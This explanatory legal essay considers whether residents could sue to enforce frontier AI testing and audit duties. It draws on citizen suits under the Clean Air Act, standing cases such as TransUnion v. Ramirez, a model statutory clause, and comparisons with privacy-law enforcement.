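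Hashim and colleagues report that after six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September, the White House task force on AI set a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, the administration can criticise it or perhaps withhold contracts. A resident has no claim, because the promises are voluntary and the company didn't make them to her.

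A member of the public who sued to enforce the accord would probably lose even if a court treated it as a contract. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), public clinics accused drug companies of charging them more than the companies' agreements with the federal government allowed. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't sue to enforce the agreements, even though the clinics were supposed to get the lower prices. A member of the public who only hopes to be safer has a weaker claim than clinics that say they were overcharged.

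A promise can become legally enforceable in other ways. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its models when none has, the FTC or a state attorney general can sue it for deception, and a customer who paid because of the claim may also sue. A large developer that writes the audit into its SB 53 framework must carry it out or risk a penalty, which only California's attorney general could collect. The resident might do better to press companies to put their White House promises into their California frameworks than to press the White House to enforce them.

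### How a citizen suit works

American environmental law often gives the public a bigger role in enforcement. Section 304 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed in 1970, lets "any person" bring two main kinds of suit.

One kind of citizen suit is against a polluter. The claimant must usually give the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency 60 days' notice, which gives the company time to comply and officials time to take over the case. If the state or federal government is already diligently pursuing the same breach in court, the citizen can't start a separate suit but may be able to join the government's. A judge can order the company to comply and can impose a penalty, currently more than $120,000 a day for each violation. The penalty goes to the US Treasury rather than the claimant, though up to $100,000 of it can go to a project that helps the environment or public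 health. The judge can make the losing side pay the claimant's lawyers and experts.

In 2010 two environmental groups sued ExxonMobil over thousands of unlawful emissions from its refinery and chemical plants in Baytown, Texas, relying largely on the company's own records. After a trial and several appeals, a federal appeals court left a $14.25 million penalty in place in December 2024. The groups could not have built this case if those records had been as secret as reports under SB 53.

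The other kind of suit is against the EPA for failing to perform a duty "which is not discretionary". The Clean Air Act requires the agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. By the early 1990s it had fallen behind on particle pollution, and the American Lung Association sued. In 1994 a judge in Arizona ordered the EPA to finish the review on a set timetable, but did not decide what the standard should be. The agency issued the country's first standards for fine particles in 1997.

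### What Congress can't create

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) tightened the rule from *Lujan* that a statutory right to sue doesn't replace a concrete injury.

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check and found a warning from TransUnion, a credit reporting company, that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell him the car, so his wife had to buy it. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar false warnings in their files.

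Congress had given consumers a right to sue over this kind of carelessness, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that most of the group lacked standing to claim damages. TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of them, a harm that resembled the long-recognized legal wrong of defamation. The other 6,332 had false warnings in their files that nobody outside the company had seen. Justice Kavanaugh compared these warnings to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. He wrote that Congress can give legal protection to real harms that the law had ignored, but it may not "simply enact an injury into existence".

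Kavanaugh also imagined a factory in Maine that breaks a pollution law. A neighbour whose land it pollutes can sue, but a person in Hawaii can't, even if Congress has authorised both to sue. This example is hard to apply to frontier AI, because if a model could cause a catastrophe anywhere, either everyone counts as a neighbour or no one does.

Parts of the ruling help the resident, who wants an injunction. The majority accepted that a risk of future harm can support a suit for an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial, though not usually a claim for damages. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Court also let people sue a company that was discharging too much mercury into a South Carolina river, because they reasonably feared the water and had stopped swimming and fishing there. They didn't have to prove damage to the river. Someone who stopped using a hospital because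 of its untested AI might make a similar argument, but a person who fears a worldwide catastrophe can't avoid the danger that way.

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that a company's violation of a duty it owes to an individual should be enough to give that person standing. If the duty is owed to the whole community, he would require the claimant to show some further damage. Even his approach would help the resident only if Congress wrote the testing duty as one owed to her personally.

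### A clause for the resident

A short clause could avoid some of these problems:

> The Secretary shall issue standards for testing frontier models within 180 days. A developer shall carry out those tests and publish the results at least 60 days before releasing a model. After 10 days' written notice, any person may sue a developer that breaches this duty, or the Secretary for missing the deadline. Nobody may sue a developer that the Secretary is already suing over the same breach. The court may order compliance and award costs, but not damages.

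Suppose the Secretary of Commerce has issued no standards by day 200, and the resident gives notice and sues. A judge can see that the deadline has passed and order the Secretary to issue the standards by a new date, but the Secretary can still choose weak ones. In federal court, the resident would also have to show that the lack of standards puts her personally in danger. A patient whose hospital was about to adopt an untested model could show this more easily.

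Suppose the standards exist and a developer announces that it will release a model in seven weeks without publishing any test results. The resident can sue over the missing information, the kind of injury the voters had in *Akins*. After *TransUnion*, she would be wise to show how she would have used the information, such as to decide whether to use the model for her own medical questions. Because the developer can't publish results without first doing the tests, a court order forbidding the release until the results are published would get the resident the safety tests she wanted from the beginning.

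The notice period before a lawsuit matters because AI companies can release a model much faster than anyone can build a power station. If plaintiffs had to give the 60 days' notice that the Clean Air Act usually requires, a model could be in public use before they could sue. Even 10 days would be too long if the company kept its plan secret until the morning of the release. A judge could still order the company to withdraw a model that people use through its website, but could not order it to retrieve copies that they had already downloaded.

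The clause also can't help if the company publishes alarming results and releases the model anyway. Congress could add a ban on releasing models that fail, and let anyone enforce it. The resident would then be suing over the danger itself rather than over missing information, so she would again have to prove that the danger was imminent and substantial.

Congress could try giving the person who sues a share of the penalty. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a person who sues for money owed to the federal government, in return for part of it, has standing because the government has assigned her part of its claim. That might work for an AI penalty, but it would give people a reason to sue for profit. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that such suits are unconstitutional because they give the government's power to someone it hasn't properly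 appointed.

Standing would be much less of an obstacle if a state passed the same clause. State courts don't have to follow *TransUnion*, so California's legislature could let residents enforce a testing law in state court without proving an injury.

### Should private people enforce AI law?

Opponents of private enforcement, such as the centrist think tank Progressive Policy Institute, fear that lawyers would bring suits for profit and that judges would interpret the same statute differently. Supporters answer that agencies may lack staff or become too close to the companies they regulate.

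Privacy law provides some evidence for each side. Since 2008 an Illinois statute has let people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. In 2023 the state's highest court held that each scan was a separate violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees had scanned their fingerprints to use company computers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery. Opponents can fairly cite this as a case of penalties far larger than the harm.

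Texas has a similar privacy law that only its attorney general can enforce. The state first used it in 2022, more than a decade after passing it, to sue Facebook's owner, Meta. Users in Illinois had sued over much the same facial recognition feature in 2015 and later settled for $650 million. Texas eventually settled for more, $1.4 billion, but the private suit came seven years earlier, which matters more than the size of the settlement for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

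The fear of suits for profit is also well founded in California, where Proposition 65 requires companies to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Private enforcers can keep a quarter of any penalty, and most of the money from their settlements has gone to lawyers' fees. The Clean Air Act largely avoids this problem by sending penalties to the Treasury, though lawyers can still bring weak cases hoping to collect fees. A legislature could reduce the risk of inconsistent rules by sending every case to one court, as federal election law does for people whose complaints the FEC has dismissed.

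Suits against the regulator carry less risk of either problem, because they offer plaintiffs no share of a penalty and usually concern only whether the agency missed a deadline. Critics say these suits let pressure groups set an agency's priorities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2014 that 9 of the 32 major rules the EPA had issued over about five years followed settlements of deadline suits. EPA officials told the auditors that the settlements affected the timing of rules but not their content. An AI regulator with a small staff might still have to postpone urgent work to meet a deadline that someone had sued to enforce.

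In June, Trahan and Obernolte proposed a compromise that would let state attorneys general share in enforcement. *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the federal government would then not be "a single point of failure". The idea looks realistic, since California, Florida and eight other states have already sued OpenAI. Fifty attorneys general are unlikely to all neglect the same breach, and they aren't paid a share of the penalty. But most are elected politicians, who may prefer a popular case about children and chatbots to a technical one about a missing risk assessment. They also can't easily make a federal agency issue an overdue standard.

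Congress could combine the two by leaving penalties to federal and state officials and letting the public sue the regulator over missed deadlines. The resident could then sue to enforce the deadline for testing standards, but she would still depend on an official to act if a developer ignored the standards.
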